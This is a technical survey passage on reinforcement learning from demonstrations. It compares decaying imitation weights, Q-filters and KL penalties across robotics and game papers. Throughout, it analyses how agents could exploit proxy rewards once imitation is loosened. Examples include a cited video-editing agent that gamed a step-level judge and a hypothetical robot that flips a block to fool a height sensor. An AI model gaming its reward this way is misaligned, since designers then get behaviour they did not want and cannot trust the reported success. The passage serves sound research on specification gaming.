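Each of these limits defines a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to remain reliable. LOGO keeps δ at 0.01 and shrinks δₖ during training. The limit δₖ restricts how far the demonstrations can move the agent back toward the demonstrators in one round, but not how far the agent can be from them. When δₖ is close to zero, only ordinary reinforcement learning is left, and the agent can keep moving away from the demonstrators in small steps as long as doing so increases its reward.

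Although the idea resembles DAPG's schedule, LOGO decides when to shrink the region by looking at the agent's results. After a waiting period, the rule is

δₖ ← α · δₖ, if this round's average return is above the average of the past 10 rounds

and δₖ stays as it is otherwise. The return is the total reward of an episode, and α was 0.95 for the simulated robots that hopped, ran and walked. These robots learned from the recordings of a partly trained agent.

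On the hopping robot, Rengarajan and colleagues set α to 1, so that the region never shrank, and performance stayed close to that of the demonstrations. When they delayed the decay until round 500 or round 1,000, performance rose as soon as the decay began. This is good evidence, though from only one simulated task, that the constraint itself limited the agent's performance, since an agent that merely needed more practice would not be expected to improve at exactly those points.

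Rengarajan's team also proves a lower bound on the change in expected return from a round of training. While the demonstrators are still better than the agent, following them adds a positive term to the bound. Once they are not, the guidance can only lower the bound, by an amount that goes to zero as δₖ does. The proof covers only the proxy reward.

Staying close to a demonstrator can also be unsafe. In another experiment, Rengarajan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. The demonstrator had learned in a simpler simulator without obstacles, and it almost always crashed. LOGO used the demonstrator to learn how to reach the point, and used a laser scanner and a penalty of 1 per collision to learn to avoid the obstacle. A tight constraint would have preserved the crashes. Loosening it made the robot safer because the reward penalized collisions,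 which were absent from the demonstrator's training.

### Waiting for signs of progress

*EaDex* makes the decay depend on whether a robot hand has learned to touch the object properly. Its demonstrations come from a single depth camera pointed at a person's hands, so they are cheap and noisy. The agent's reward has four parts: one for moving the object along its demonstrated path, one for matching the demonstrator's hand positions, one for matching the demonstrator's commands, and one for making suitable contact. Only the two parts that copy the hand decay. At training epoch e, each of their weights changes by the rule

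w ← max(w_min, γw), if e ≥ e_wait, e − e_last ≥ C, r̄ ≥ τ and l̄ ≥ T

where γ is between 0 and 1. The first two conditions are clocks, since they require a minimum number of epochs before the decay begins and at least C epochs between one cut and the next. The other two measure progress. The contact reward, averaged over a window of recent epochs, must reach the threshold τ, and the average episode length must reach T, which rules out an agent whose attempts keep ending early. The paper gives no values for these settings.

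To test the rule, *EaDex* trained three pairs of robot hands to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer, once with decaying weights and once with constant weights, keeping the demonstrations, reward and amount of training the same. An attempt succeeded if the object stayed on its platform and its hinge opened by more than 45 degrees. Average success across the nine combinations of hands and object was 36.5 percent with decay and 23.5 percent without it. The paper attributes the gain to noise in the demonstrations, which the agent has to keep copying if the weights stay constant.

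Decay also scored higher with cleaner recordings from ARCTIC, a public dataset of two-handed manipulation. The scores with and without decay were 58 and 9 percent for a ketchup bottle, 23 and 9 for a waffle iron, and 35 and 28 for a mixer. These results are weaker evidence, because *EaDex* took the scores without decay from another group's paper instead of rerunning that system, and the ketchup result has a spread of 28 points between runs. Neither experiment tested decay based only on elapsed time, so they support decay in general more than the contact trigger.

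*UniBYD* uses success itself as the trigger. It trains grippers and hands with two, three or five fingers from recordings of human hands, which means that a perfect copy is often impossible. Its reward combines an imitation reward at every step with a single bonus for completing the task. At first the imitation weight is 1 and the bonus has a weight of 0. This lasts until epoch 150, or until the success rate over the last 100 episodes passes 80 percent at some point after epoch 100. From then on the weights depend on that success rate, SR:

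f = 2(SR − 0.2), kept between 0 and 1

w_imitation = max(0.2, 1 − f)

w_goal = max(0.2, 3f)

With the published settings, the formulas give these weights:

| Recent success rate | Imitation weight | Goal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 70% or more | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The transition is smooth if it starts at epoch 150 with a mediocre agent, but if the agent passes 80 percent before then, its imitation weight drops from 1 to 0.2 in a single step.

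*UniBYD* describes the influence of imitation at the floor of 0.2 as nearly negligible, but it seems larger when calculated from the paper's reward values. The task-completion bonus is 20, or 60 at full weight, and is given once per episode. The imitation rewards listed for a five-fingered hand total up to 11.8 per step, or about 2.4 at the floor, so 25 steps of close imitation earn as much as completing the task. About half of this comes from keeping the object on its demonstrated path, which the task requires anyway. Fingertip positions account for another 3.65 of the 11.8, so a hand that ignored them entirely would lose 0.73 per step at the floor, or the equivalent of the bonus in about 80 steps. A floor like this therefore still constrains the agent, probably usefully.

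*UniBYD* also has a component that depends only on training time. Early in training, the simulator executes a blend of the agent's action and the demonstrator's, and an artificial force holds the object near its intended path. Both forms of help decrease linearly and end at epoch 150.

Adding the goal bonus and the changing weights to an agent trained on imitation alone raised average success by 35 percentage points. For a single five-fingered hand, success rose from 14 to 63 percent. Both were added at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The resulting behaviour does look skilled. People lift a certain mug with three fingers through the handle, but the robot's fingers were too wide for that. The trained hand put two fingers through, pinched the handle with its thumb and index finger, and braced the mug with its little finger.

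### What each trigger responds to

When the imitation weight decays with time, the decay doesn't depend on what the agent does. DAPG's schedule cuts the weight to a tenth in 45 rounds whether the agent has mastered the task, made no progress or found a bug in the simulator. If the task is harder than the engineer expected, the guidance disappears while the agent still needs it. Exploiting a bug neither speeds up the decay nor stops it.

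A progress trigger avoids loosening the constraint on an agent that is still failing. LOGO's rule does this less well than it appears to, because returns vary from round to round. If an agent has stopped improving and its returns fluctuate evenly around a constant level, about half of its rounds will still beat the average of the previous ten. With α = 0.95, δₖ then keeps shrinking without any progress, halving about every 27 rounds, compared with every 13.5 when every round is an improvement.

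*EaDex* lowers its imitation weights every C epochs, down to a floor, as long as the contact reward stays above a fixed level, even if the reward stops improving. If the agent's grip later fails, the decay pauses, but the weights do not go back up. *UniBYD* does restore guidance when performance drops, raising its imitation weight from 0.2 to 0.8 if success falls from 60 to 30 percent.

An exploit that passes the success check never causes such a drop. Suppose an agent trained with *UniBYD*'s rule completes the task as intended in 40 percent of its attempts, then finds a trick that passes the check in another 20 percent. Its recorded success rate rises to 60 percent, so the imitation weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the goal weight rises from 1.2 to 2.4. These changes double the bonus for the trick and cut the penalty for departing from the demonstrations to a third, which gives the agent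 more reason to use the trick.

The success check also changes during *UniBYD*'s training. Early on, an attempt fails if the thumb, index or middle finger strays too far from its demonstrated position, or if a fingertip comes too close to the object when the demonstrator was not touching it. Once the success rate passes a threshold, *UniBYD* drops both conditions and requires only a minimum number of contact points and that the object stay within position and orientation limits. Dropping conditions makes success easier to achieve, which can raise the success rate and lower the imitation weight further. However, the limits on the object get stricter during training, with the position tolerance shrinking to about a third of its original size.

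Those limits strongly affect which exploits an agent could find. *UniBYD* and *EaDex* both relax how closely the robot's hand must follow the human hand, but they keep rewarding the agent for moving the object as the demonstrator did. Turning a block upside down to raise its bottom face would earn little under either system, because the block would be in the wrong orientation. The agent can still vary how its hand moves the object, which could include prying, scraping or squeezing too hard. A reward for an outcome that the demonstrations specify in less detail would leave more room for exploits.

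LOGO, EaDex and UniBYD all decide when to loosen the imitation constraint based on something the agent is trained to increase. An engineer could instead use a measure that is not part of the reward, such as a person's rating of recorded attempts. The same choice arises for a decaying KL coefficient and for Q-filters, which researchers have compared with linear decay.

### Behaviour after the decay

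One could test whether loosening the constraint leads to exploits by comparing unintended behaviour before and after the decay, or between decayed and constant weights. DAPG, LOGO and *EaDex* report neither comparison, though some of their other results are relevant.

Rajeswaran and colleagues judged from video how human-like their robot hands' movements were, because they had no good way to measure this. The agents trained without demonstrations picked up the ball with the fingers in what the paper calls an unnatural and "socially unacceptable" position, gripped the hammer strangely, and used the wrist to unlatch the door. DAPG's agents moved in a much more human way. When the team changed the ball's size and mass, DAPG's agent also coped better. A follow-up paper on physical robot hands, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes DAPG as exceeding the demonstrations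 in simulation while keeping their style.

This is mildly encouraging, since the style persisted even though the schedule removes nearly all of the imitation weight. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning improves a policy through small changes, so an agent that begins with a human grip tends to refine it unless a higher-reward grip is close by. This tendency protects against exploits the agent would have to search for, but does little once the agent has found one. The comparison is also flawed because the agents without demonstrations, unlike DAPG's, trained on a shaped reward, which may have caused some of their strange movements.

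Rengarajan and colleagues used one reward for training and another for evaluation, which is closer to a test of whether the proxy and the true reward diverge. In training, for example, the hopping robot earned a point at each time step once it had moved 2 units from its start. They then scored it on the task's standard, more detailed reward. LOGO's agents did nearly as well on that reward as agents trained on it directly, so loosening the constraint did not lead them to earn the sparse training reward through behavior that scores badly on the detailed one. But both rewards mostly measure forward movement, so an ugly or damaging gait could do well on both.

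*EaDex* reports only measures of task success. *UniBYD* also reports errors in the object's position and orientation, and a score from 0 to 10 for how well the robot's technique suits its hand. Language models and 100 volunteers who did not know which attempts had succeeded gave the scores. The score tends to reward useful departures from human technique, and was not designed to find harmful ones. On physical robots, the trained policies succeeded in 93 of 150 attempts. The most common cause of failure, in 19 percent of attempts, was an unintended collision between the hand and the object, a kind of event that training had penalized early on and later ignored. *UniBYD* attributes its real-world losses to differences between the simulator and reality, but it did not report physical trials of an agent that kept the condition, so it is unclear whether dropping the condition contributed.

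The clearest measurement of an exploit comes from a system without demonstrations. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains an AI agent to edit video with software tools. A judge scores each step, and this process reward is added to a reward for the final result, much as an imitation reward would be. With a constant weight on the process reward, the agent learned to keep gathering evidence with its tools without delivering an edit. It ran out of its allowance in 44.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for an agent trained only on the final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the exploit.

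In that case the agent was exploiting the guidance, so removing it helped. An imitation term is harder to exploit, though an agent can still collect an imitation reward for copying motions that accomplish nothing. After update 30, the video agent's process reward kept rising while its reward for results fell. A trigger based on the process reward would have indicated steady progress. The researchers caught the problem because they were also tracking results, and they chose the schedule by hand after seeing the two rewards diverge.

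## Q-filters, which imitate only when the demonstration looks better

A Q-filter loosens the demonstration constraint separately in each recorded state, keeping the behaviour cloning loss only where the critic assigns a higher value to the demonstrator's action than to the agent's. A decaying weight loosens the constraint in every state at once, even if the agent has surpassed its demonstrators at grasping blocks but is still worse at stacking them.

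### The algorithm

Nair and colleagues introduced the Q-filter in their block-stacking work. Their program keeps two replay buffers, which are stores of past steps that training reuses. One holds the agent's own experience and the other holds the demonstrations. Each update draws 1,024 steps from the first and 128 from the second, and trains both the critic and the actor on all of them. The critic can therefore learn what the demonstrators' actions earned before the agent is able to reproduce them. The cloning loss uses only the 128 demonstrated steps:

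L_BC = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The last factor, called an indicator, equals 1 when the inequality in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Training then changes the actor in the direction

λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC

with λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 1/128. The average squared distance from the demonstrations thus counts in full, while the average Q-value counts at a thousandth of its size. In practice this comes close to a switch. Imitation usually outweighs the critic where the filter is on, and the critic alone steers the actor where it is off.

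The filter removes the limit that a constant cloning loss puts on the agent's performance. In the earlier example of lowering blocks, the demonstrators move at 10 cm per second and the best speed is 20, so the demonstrated speed is better than the agent's only if the agent moves slower than 10 or faster than 30. If the agent starts at 5, the cloning loss and the critic's term both increase its speed until it reaches 10. The filter then turns off the cloning loss, and the critic's term alone increases the speed to 20, whereas with equal constant weights the agent settled at 15.

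Training pushes the actor towards the action to which its critic assigns the highest Q-value. If training fully succeeded, no demonstrated action would have a higher Q-value than the actor's in any recorded state, and the filter would turn off imitation everywhere. A Q-filter therefore imposes no lasting constraint and helps only while the actor falls short of the action with the highest Q-value.

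### Results on block stacking

The success rates of 99 percent on two and three blocks, reported earlier, came from an agent with a Q-filter. For taller towers Nair and colleagues mostly used a "step" reward, which pays one point for each block in place. They also tried starting some practice episodes from states in the middle of a demonstration:

| Task and reward | Q-filter | Q-filter with restarts from demonstrations | Training runs |
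|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | 2 |
| Four blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 2 |
| Five blocks, step | 49% | 50% | 2 |
| Six blocks, step | 4% | 32% | 1 |

Behaviour cloning alone never stacked four blocks. These figures are rough, because they are medians of the best success rate each run reached, with one or two runs per method.

Nair and colleagues measured the filter's contribution by training an agent that imitated regardless of the critic. With three blocks and a sparse reward, this agent learned more slowly than the filtered one. On the taller towers, the filter gave what the paper calls mixed results. They suggest that the step reward gives the agent so much information that it relies less on the demonstrations, so flaws in them matter less. If so, the filter is most useful where rewards are sparse, which is also where the critic has the least to learn from.

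Removing the cloning loss harmed learning much more than removing the filter. Without the loss, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never succeeded on the longer tasks.

### An untrained critic switches the guidance off

Engineers want the agent to imitate a lot at first and less later. Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, found that the original filter does nearly the opposite. They used simulated robot arms that pushed a block, slid a puck, or picked up and placed a block. Hand-written controllers, which could propose an action in any state, took the place of recordings. The controller for picking and placing solved every test case, while the one for sliding solved 21 percent.

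Bøhn and colleagues tracked the share of training steps at which the filter was on. The share typically started low, then settled between 30 and 50 percent. The pattern was similar on all the tasks, whether the controller was perfect or poor.

They give two reasons. The first is that the actor learns to maximize the critic's estimates much faster than those estimates become accurate, so it soon finds actions that the critic overrates and scores above the controller's action. The second is that a robot acts many times a second, so one action hardly changes what happens next. At 50 actions per second, the filter compares two futures that differ by a fiftieth of a second of movement. Their Q-values are almost equal, so random errors in the critic often determine which is larger.

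Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, found the same fault when using a simulated arm that pushed blocks across a table. Given 120 human demonstrations, the agent with the original filter learned more slowly than one with a more lenient filter. They attribute this to the original filter removing most of the demonstrated steps from the cloning loss.

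### On and off

Another problem is that the filter is either fully on or fully off. Suppose the demonstrator goes around an obstacle on the left, the agent goes around on the right, and both routes are equally good. Any small change in the critic can tip the comparison, so the actor gets a strong pull to the left in one update and none in the next.

Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) report in *SCAPE* that this on/off property tends to produce oscillating gradients that keep the policy from converging. They trained robots to handle fragile objects and added a rule that replaces the demonstrations with the agent's own past experience once its success rate passes a threshold, which was 65 percent in the block task. Among agents using the Q-filter, those with this rule had higher average success and varied less between runs. This result fits their explanation, but the improvement may have another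 cause, because the rule changes what the agent imitates as well as how steadily it imitates.

After the switch, the imitation term contains no human behaviour, so an agent that passed the threshold by using an exploit would go on to imitate that exploit.

### Q-filters against decaying weights

*Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, by Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023), contains the result least favourable to the filter. Their method clones a network from 100 demonstrations of mixed quality, and penalizes the agent for departing from that network's actions. The weight on the penalty falls in a straight line during training. They replaced this schedule with a Q-filter for three simulated walking robots. The table gives total rewards, with an agent trained without demonstrations for comparison:

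| Robot | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Decreasing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,376 | 1,810 | 4,704 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,102 | 1,631 | 7,602 |
| Walker2d | 2,319 | 3,156 | 4,065 |

The filter did worse than the schedule on every robot, and on two of them it did worse than training without demonstrations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the filter has no smooth transition and the critic's early mistakes weaken the guidance.

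The comparison also changed more than the filter. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), starts the schedule with a weight of 3 on imitation and 0.2 on the critic, a ratio of 15 to 1. In its formula for the filtered agent, the two terms have equal weight from the start. The critic's early mistakes would therefore have hurt the filtered agent more even if the filter had never switched imitation off. The original Q-filter algorithm also trained the critic on the demonstrations, but this comparison did not, so the critic had less basis for judging the demonstrators' actions. (The 2021 text puts the performance loss from the filter on Ant at about 20 percent, but the numbers in its table give 62 percent.) The results are good evidence against adding a bare Q-filter to this method, but weaker evidence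 against Q-filters in general.

Bøhn and colleagues also tested a linear schedule that reduced the imitation weight to zero over 500,000 steps. Agents trained this way generally learned fastest at first, because they imitated every demonstration while the filters were still rejecting good ones. By the end, they matched the filters on pushing and did slightly worse than the team's improved filter on picking and placing, but on sliding only one of five runs had any success. The team deliberately used one schedule for all three tasks to show the drawbacks of not tuning it. A schedule tuned for sliding might have done well, but finding one takes repeated training runs, whereas tuning the filter takes few or none.

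The choice between a schedule and a filter therefore depends on how well the engineer knows the task and how good the critic is. A schedule protects the guidance from a bad critic early in training, but the engineer has to know roughly how long the agent will need that guidance. A filter adapts to the task, but only once the critic is accurate enough. All of these comparisons measure success or total reward, so they don't show which method leads to more exploits.

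### Repairs

The simplest repair is a tolerance margin. Rigter and colleagues keep the cloning loss on when

Q(s, a_demo) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε|Q(s, π(s))|

so that the agent's action has to look clearly better before imitation stops. They used ε = 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a physical robot that drove through a partly closed door. They suggest starting with a large ε and lowering it gradually, which would combine the filter with a schedule.

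Bøhn and colleagues changed the comparison by training a separate Q-function, Q^G, on data from the hand-written controller and then freezing it. Their filter allows imitation when Q^G(s, a_guide) > Q(s, π(s)). This compares the expected return if the controller continues to the end with the expected return if the agent does, and Q^G is reliable from the first update. As intended, the filter copied much of what the perfect controller did and less of what the weaker ones did, and it imitated less as the agent improved. The agent was considerably more successful at picking and placing than with the original filter, while final performance on the other two tasks was the same.

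Starting the agent's own critic from Q^G didn't produce this gain. The original filter performed about the same with or without that initialization, and the improved method without its cloning loss did about as badly as an agent with no guide. A drawback of the new comparison is that the filter attributes any difference in value between the two futures to the first action, although the difference may come from something much later.

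Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, replaced the on/off decision with a proportion, in a method called Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT). It first clones a policy, π_BC, from the demonstrations. During further training it takes a batch of states the agent has visited, and sets λ to the fraction of them in which the critic rates π_BC's action above the agent's. The actor then maximizes

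(1 − λ) · E[Q(s, π(s))] − αλ · E‖a_demo − π(s_demo)‖²

where α is a fixed weight and E stands for an average. If the cloned action looks better in 60 percent of states, λ is 0.6 for the whole update. No single comparison can change the gradient much.

This soft filter matched a carefully designed linear schedule, and the agent learned faster on some tasks. Results also varied much less between runs on one set of simulated tasks. On a physical arm, with one demonstration and an hour of practice per task, ROT succeeded in 90.1 percent of attempts over 14 tasks, against 36.1 percent for cloning alone. But ROT trains its critic with an unusual reward that measures how closely an attempt resembles the demonstration, so an agent that departs from the demonstrated actions still has to reproduce what the demonstration looked like. ROT's success therefore doesn't show that soft filtering is safe with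 an ordinary task reward.

The most direct answer to an unreliable critic is to estimate how unreliable it is. Zhu and colleagues train several critics and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For the demonstrator's action, the critics' estimates have a mean Q_d and a standard deviation σ_d. For the agent's action these are Q_π and σ_π. One version of their method, SPReD-P, multiplies the cloning loss by the estimated probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

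p = Φ((Q_d − Q_π) / √(σ_d² + σ_π²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so p is 0.5 when the means are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the critics more consistently rate one action above the other. The other version, SPReD-E, uses exp(A/β) − 1, clipped to between 0 and 1, where A = Q_d − Q_π and β grows with the spread of the estimates. Because of the clipping, the agent does not imitate at all when its own action has the higher mean.

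Zhu and colleagues prove that continuous weights give cloning gradients with less variance than on/off decisions. For example, if a demonstrated step has gradient g and errors in the critic switch the filter on half the time, the step's contribution jumps between g and 0, with a variance of g²/4. A constant weight of 0.5 gives the same average with no variance. This presumes that the on/off decisions are noisy, since a filter that was reliably off would have no variance either. In their tests on eight robotics tasks, the largest gain was in block stacking, where their method succeeded in 92 percent of attempts, compared with 6.4 percent for an existing method after the same amount of practice.

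### The filter judges by the proxy reward

Each of these repairs helps the filter predict more accurately which action will collect more reward. The critic learns this from the proxy reward, and the comparison contains no other information about what the designer wanted.

In some state, a perfectly accurate critic might assign a value of 10 to the demonstrator's action and 14 to the agent's. The agent's action may be valued more highly because the agent has found a steadier grip, or because it has found that turning the block over satisfies the height sensor.

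| | Steadier grip | Turned block |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy value of the demonstrator's action | 10 | 10 |
| Proxy value of the agent's action | 14 | 14 |
| True value of the demonstrator's action | 10 | 10 |
| True value of the agent's action | 14 | 2 |
| Q-filter | Off | Off |

The filter receives the same two Q-values in both cases, so it must give the same output, even though dropping the imitation gains the designer 4 in the first case and loses the designer 8 in the second. No rule that uses only these Q-values can distinguish the two cases.

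The repaired filters behave as follows when the values are 10 and 14:

| Method | Imitation in this state |
|---|---|
| Margin of 0.02 or 0.1 | Off |
| Frozen Q-function for the guide | Off |
| ROT | The state counts as 0 in the average that sets λ |
| SPReD-P, both standard deviations 4 | Weight 0.24 |
| SPReD-P, both standard deviations 1 | Weight 0.002 |
| SPReD-E | Weight 0 |

A margin would keep imitation on only if ε were above 4/14, or about 0.29, and a margin that large would also hold back the steadier grip. Uncertainty estimates help with a different problem, that of a critic overrating an action. When the agent tries such an action, it does not get the predicted reward, and the estimate falls. With a real exploit, the agent does get the reward. The critics' estimates move closer together as the agent practises the exploit, so SPReD-P moves from the fourth row of the table to the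 fifth.

The size of the advantage doesn't affect the original filter either. A constant cloning loss penalizes every departure from the demonstrations, so an exploit has to gain enough reward to outweigh the penalty. With a Q-filter, an exploit worth 10.01 removes the penalty as completely as one worth 1,000. A schedule keeps some penalty on an exploit that the agent finds early, but the filter removes it as soon as the critic learns the exploit's higher value, and in the same states where the exploit is available. Carey's warning about unlimited losses, reported earlier, also applies to the filtered method.

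A failure of Haldar and colleagues' robot suggests how this can happen without any obvious fault in the reward. ROT did much worse on the difficult task of putting a peg in a box than on most other tasks. The team suggests this is because a peg in the box and a peg behind it look much the same from the camera's position. If the reward is the same for both outcomes, a critic trained on it will value them equally, and the filter has no basis for favoring the demonstrator's movement.

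The filter can also help when the reward is right and the demonstrators are wrong. Kim and colleagues used 25 demonstrations in which the gripper closed fully, regardless of how fragile the object was, but their reward penalised the estimated force. Agents that imitated without a filter consistently broke the block during practice, while agents with the filter could reject the crushing grip. Combined with the switch to the agent's own experience, the filter led to complete success in the block task. An exploit is the opposite case, in which the demonstrators respect something that the designer left out of the reward.

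### How far imitation elsewhere limits the damage

One defense of the filter is that it switches off imitation only where the agent's action looks better. If the exploit is available in only a few states, the agent still imitates its demonstrators in all the others, whereas a schedule that has run out ends imitation everywhere.

This is true, and it matters for harm that builds up over many steps. An agent that still grasps and carries blocks as people do won't scrape them across the table. But many exploits need only one departure from the demonstrations. If an agent copies its demonstrators for 99 steps and turns the block over on the hundredth, the 99 copied steps don't make the tower any better. Imitation may even make the exploit easier, because an agent has to grasp a block before it can turn it over, and the demonstrations show it how to grasp.

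The region where the filter switches off imitation also grows. As the critic learns, the exploit's value spreads backwards through the states that lead to it, shrinking by the usual 2 percent per step. Sixteen steps away, an exploit worth 14 is still worth 14 × 0.98¹⁶, or about 10.1. If the demonstrated route is worth 10 there, leaving it looks better. The original filter can switch off imitation even further away, because its estimate for the demonstrator's action assumes that the agent takes that one action and then returns to its own policy. Once the agent is heading for the exploit, the filter compares heading there now with heading there slightly later, and each step of delay lowers the value by 2 percent. The only imitation left is imitation that, by the critic's estimate, doesn't reduce the proxy reward.

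ROT weakens the reply further because it applies one λ to every state. Suppose the cloned policy's action looks better in 60 percent of states, and then the agent discovers an exploit that reduces this share to 30 percent. The imitation term's weight relative to the critic's falls from 1.5α to about 0.43α, even in states unrelated to the exploit.

A better version of the reply relies on how neural networks learn. The agent has one network for all states, so it can't easily change its action in one state without also changing it in similar ones. Suppose the network had to give the same action a in a state with an exploit and a neighbouring state where the filter is on, because it couldn't distinguish them. With the weights that Nair and colleagues used, it would roughly maximize 0.001·Q(a) − (a − a_demo)². Even if the Q-value rose by 100 for each unit of movement towards the exploit, the agent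 would move only 0.05 units from the demonstration. This protection is strong, but it weakens as the network learns to tell the two states apart, and it doesn't cover exploits far from anything the demonstrators did, which have no neighbouring states where the filter is on.

Imitation can also stop the agent from finding the exploit, since the filter can't respond to a reward the critic has not been trained on. This works better against more complicated exploits. In the block-stacking experiments, the agent took a uniformly random action on one step in ten. If 1 percent of random actions trigger an exploit, the agent has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 at each step, and nearly 10 percent in an episode of 100 steps. It will probably find the exploit within a few dozen episodes, and the critic can then learn from that event repeatedly through the replay buffer. If the exploit takes three such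 actions in a row, the chance is about one in a billion from any given step, and an agent that otherwise behaves like its demonstrators may never find it.

Those experiments included one behaviour that earned reward without completing the task. In the four-block task, an agent trained without the cloning loss placed one more block and then paused, because another attempt risked knocking over a block that was already earning reward. The filtered agent built the tower. Pausing earns less proxy reward than finishing, so an accurate critic rates the demonstrated actions higher and the filter keeps imitation on. The filter would turn imitation off if an exploit earned more proxy reward than the demonstrations.

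## KL penalties in games and robotics that are scheduled, kept or dropped

A Q-filter uses the critic's value estimates to determine when imitation stops, whereas a KL penalty requires the engineer to choose its strength at each stage of training. Researchers in games and robotics have lowered the coefficient on a schedule, kept it throughout, or dropped the penalty and relied on other restraints.

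### Kickstarting

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent, the student, with help from an agent that had already finished training, the teacher. The student chooses every action. In each state it reaches, the program also computes what the teacher would do there, and training minimizes

L_RL + λₖ · H(π_T, π_S), where H(π_T, π_S) = −Σ π_T(a|s) ln π_S(a|s)

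L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's policies, and λₖ is the imitation weight at update k. H is the cross-entropy, which equals a KL divergence between the two policies plus a term that depends only on the teacher. The cross-entropy has the same form as the usual cloning loss, but it can be applied in any state the student visits because the teacher's policy can be evaluated there.

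The researchers used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds that include mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 on a task means human level. They capped each task's score at 100 before averaging, so that superhuman reaction times on a few tasks could not carry the average. The teacher was a small network and the student a much larger one. The table gives average scores after 1 billion and 10 billion frames of experience:

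| Agent and imitation weight | 1 billion frames | 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (small network) | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large network, no teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Student, constant weight of 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Student, constant weight of 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Student, weight from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| Student, weight from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
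| Student, weight from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Student, weight from 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Student, weight from 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| Student, weight from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Student, evolved weight | 39.4 | 56.9 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that a constant penalty limits an agent. After 1 billion frames, all the students performed about equally well, and well ahead of the same large network trained without a teacher. Over the next 9 billion frames, the students with a constant penalty weight gained less than two points. They finished barely above the teacher and more than ten points below the large network trained without one.

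The timing of the decay also mattered. Under two of the slower schedules, the student finished no better than a network trained without a teacher, even though the weight had been zero for at least the last 6 billion frames. Schmitt and colleagues note that the need to reduce the weight quickly was not obvious beforehand.

Evolving the weight avoids that guesswork. In population-based training, many agents train side by side. Each agent periodically compares itself with another chosen at random, and copies its network and settings if the other is performing significantly better. Each setting, including λₖ, also occasionally changes slightly at random. The best agent's imitation weight fell to almost nothing after about 2 billion frames, close to the best hand-made schedule, and the agent's final score was within four points of the best.

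The student with the evolved weight beat its teacher by 43 percent. Much of that margin comes from its larger network, since the same network without a teacher also beat the teacher, by 31 percent. A fairer measure of what kickstarting added is the student's score of 56.9 against 51.9 for the same network without a teacher. The larger benefit was speed, as the student reached a score of 30 with about a seventh of the experience that network needed.

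Results improved further when a separate expert taught each task. The student then scored 73.8, and it needed about a tenth of the experience to match the final score of the large network trained without a teacher. Each expert had its own weight, so the student could ignore a bad one. In laser tag against a single opponent, rewards were so rare that the expert had learned nothing, and its weight quickly went to zero. The student still learned the task, using what it had learned from the expert on a three-opponent version. Overall, though, separate weights worked barely better than one evolved weight shared by all the experts.

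Population-based training lowers the imitation weight in response to performance, so it shares the weakness of the progress triggers described earlier. If one agent in the population found an exploit, its score would rise, and other agents would copy both the exploit and the low imitation weight that had allowed it. The teacher might not offer much protection either, because it is another agent trained on the same tasks rather than a person. If it had learned an exploit, the student would start by imitating it.

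### A slow decay in Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used a reference policy learned from human play. They collected about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building. A separate network inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements, and behaviour cloning on those inferred actions produced a foundation model that plays with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. They then trained this model further by behaviour cloning on videos of the first few minutes of play to produce what they call the early-game model.

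Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20. The agent earned rewards for the items along the way, from logs to iron tools. To keep it from forgetting skills it had not yet had a chance to use, Baker and colleagues added the penalty

ρ · D_KL(π_pt ‖ π) = ρ · Σ π_pt(a|s) ln [π_pt(a|s) / π(a|s)]

where π_pt is the frozen pretrained policy and π the agent's policy. The coefficient ρ plays the part of β.

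It started at 0.2, and the program multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration. An iteration here is a full cycle of collecting games and updating the networks, about 350 episodes, not a single step of play. At that rate the coefficient halves every 1,386 iterations:

ln 2 / −ln 0.9995 ≈ 1,386

The run lasted roughly 4,000 iterations over six days, so ρ ended near 0.027, or 14 percent of its starting value. By comparison, the weight in DAPG fell by half every 13.5 rounds. Baker's team chose the decay because a high coefficient kept the agent from optimizing the reward and a low one failed to protect the pretrained skills. They write that the decay guarantees the agent can eventually maximize the reward, however far it has to move from the pretrained policy. That is true in the limit, but ρ would have taken about 9,200 iterations to fall to 1 percent of its starting value, and the best agent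 was still under a penalty when training stopped.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | None (a bonus for random actions instead) | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
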